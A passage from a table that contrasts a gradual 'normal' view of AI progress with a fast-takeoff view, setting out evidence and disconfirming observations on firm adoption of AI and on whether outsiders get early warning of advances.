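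| Use by ordinary firms | Gradual change over decades | Gradual change until strong AGI, then very rapid change | About 18% of American firms use AI | **Normal:** AI replaces most office workers within a few years. **Fast:** strong AGI exists and change stays gradual. |
| Warning for outsiders | Good measurement gives people time to respond | Companies may get far ahead before outsiders notice | METR reported Anthropic's speed-up about a year after it began | **Normal:** a catastrophe comes before any public measure shows the danger. **Fast:** outsiders see each major advance long before it can do harm. |
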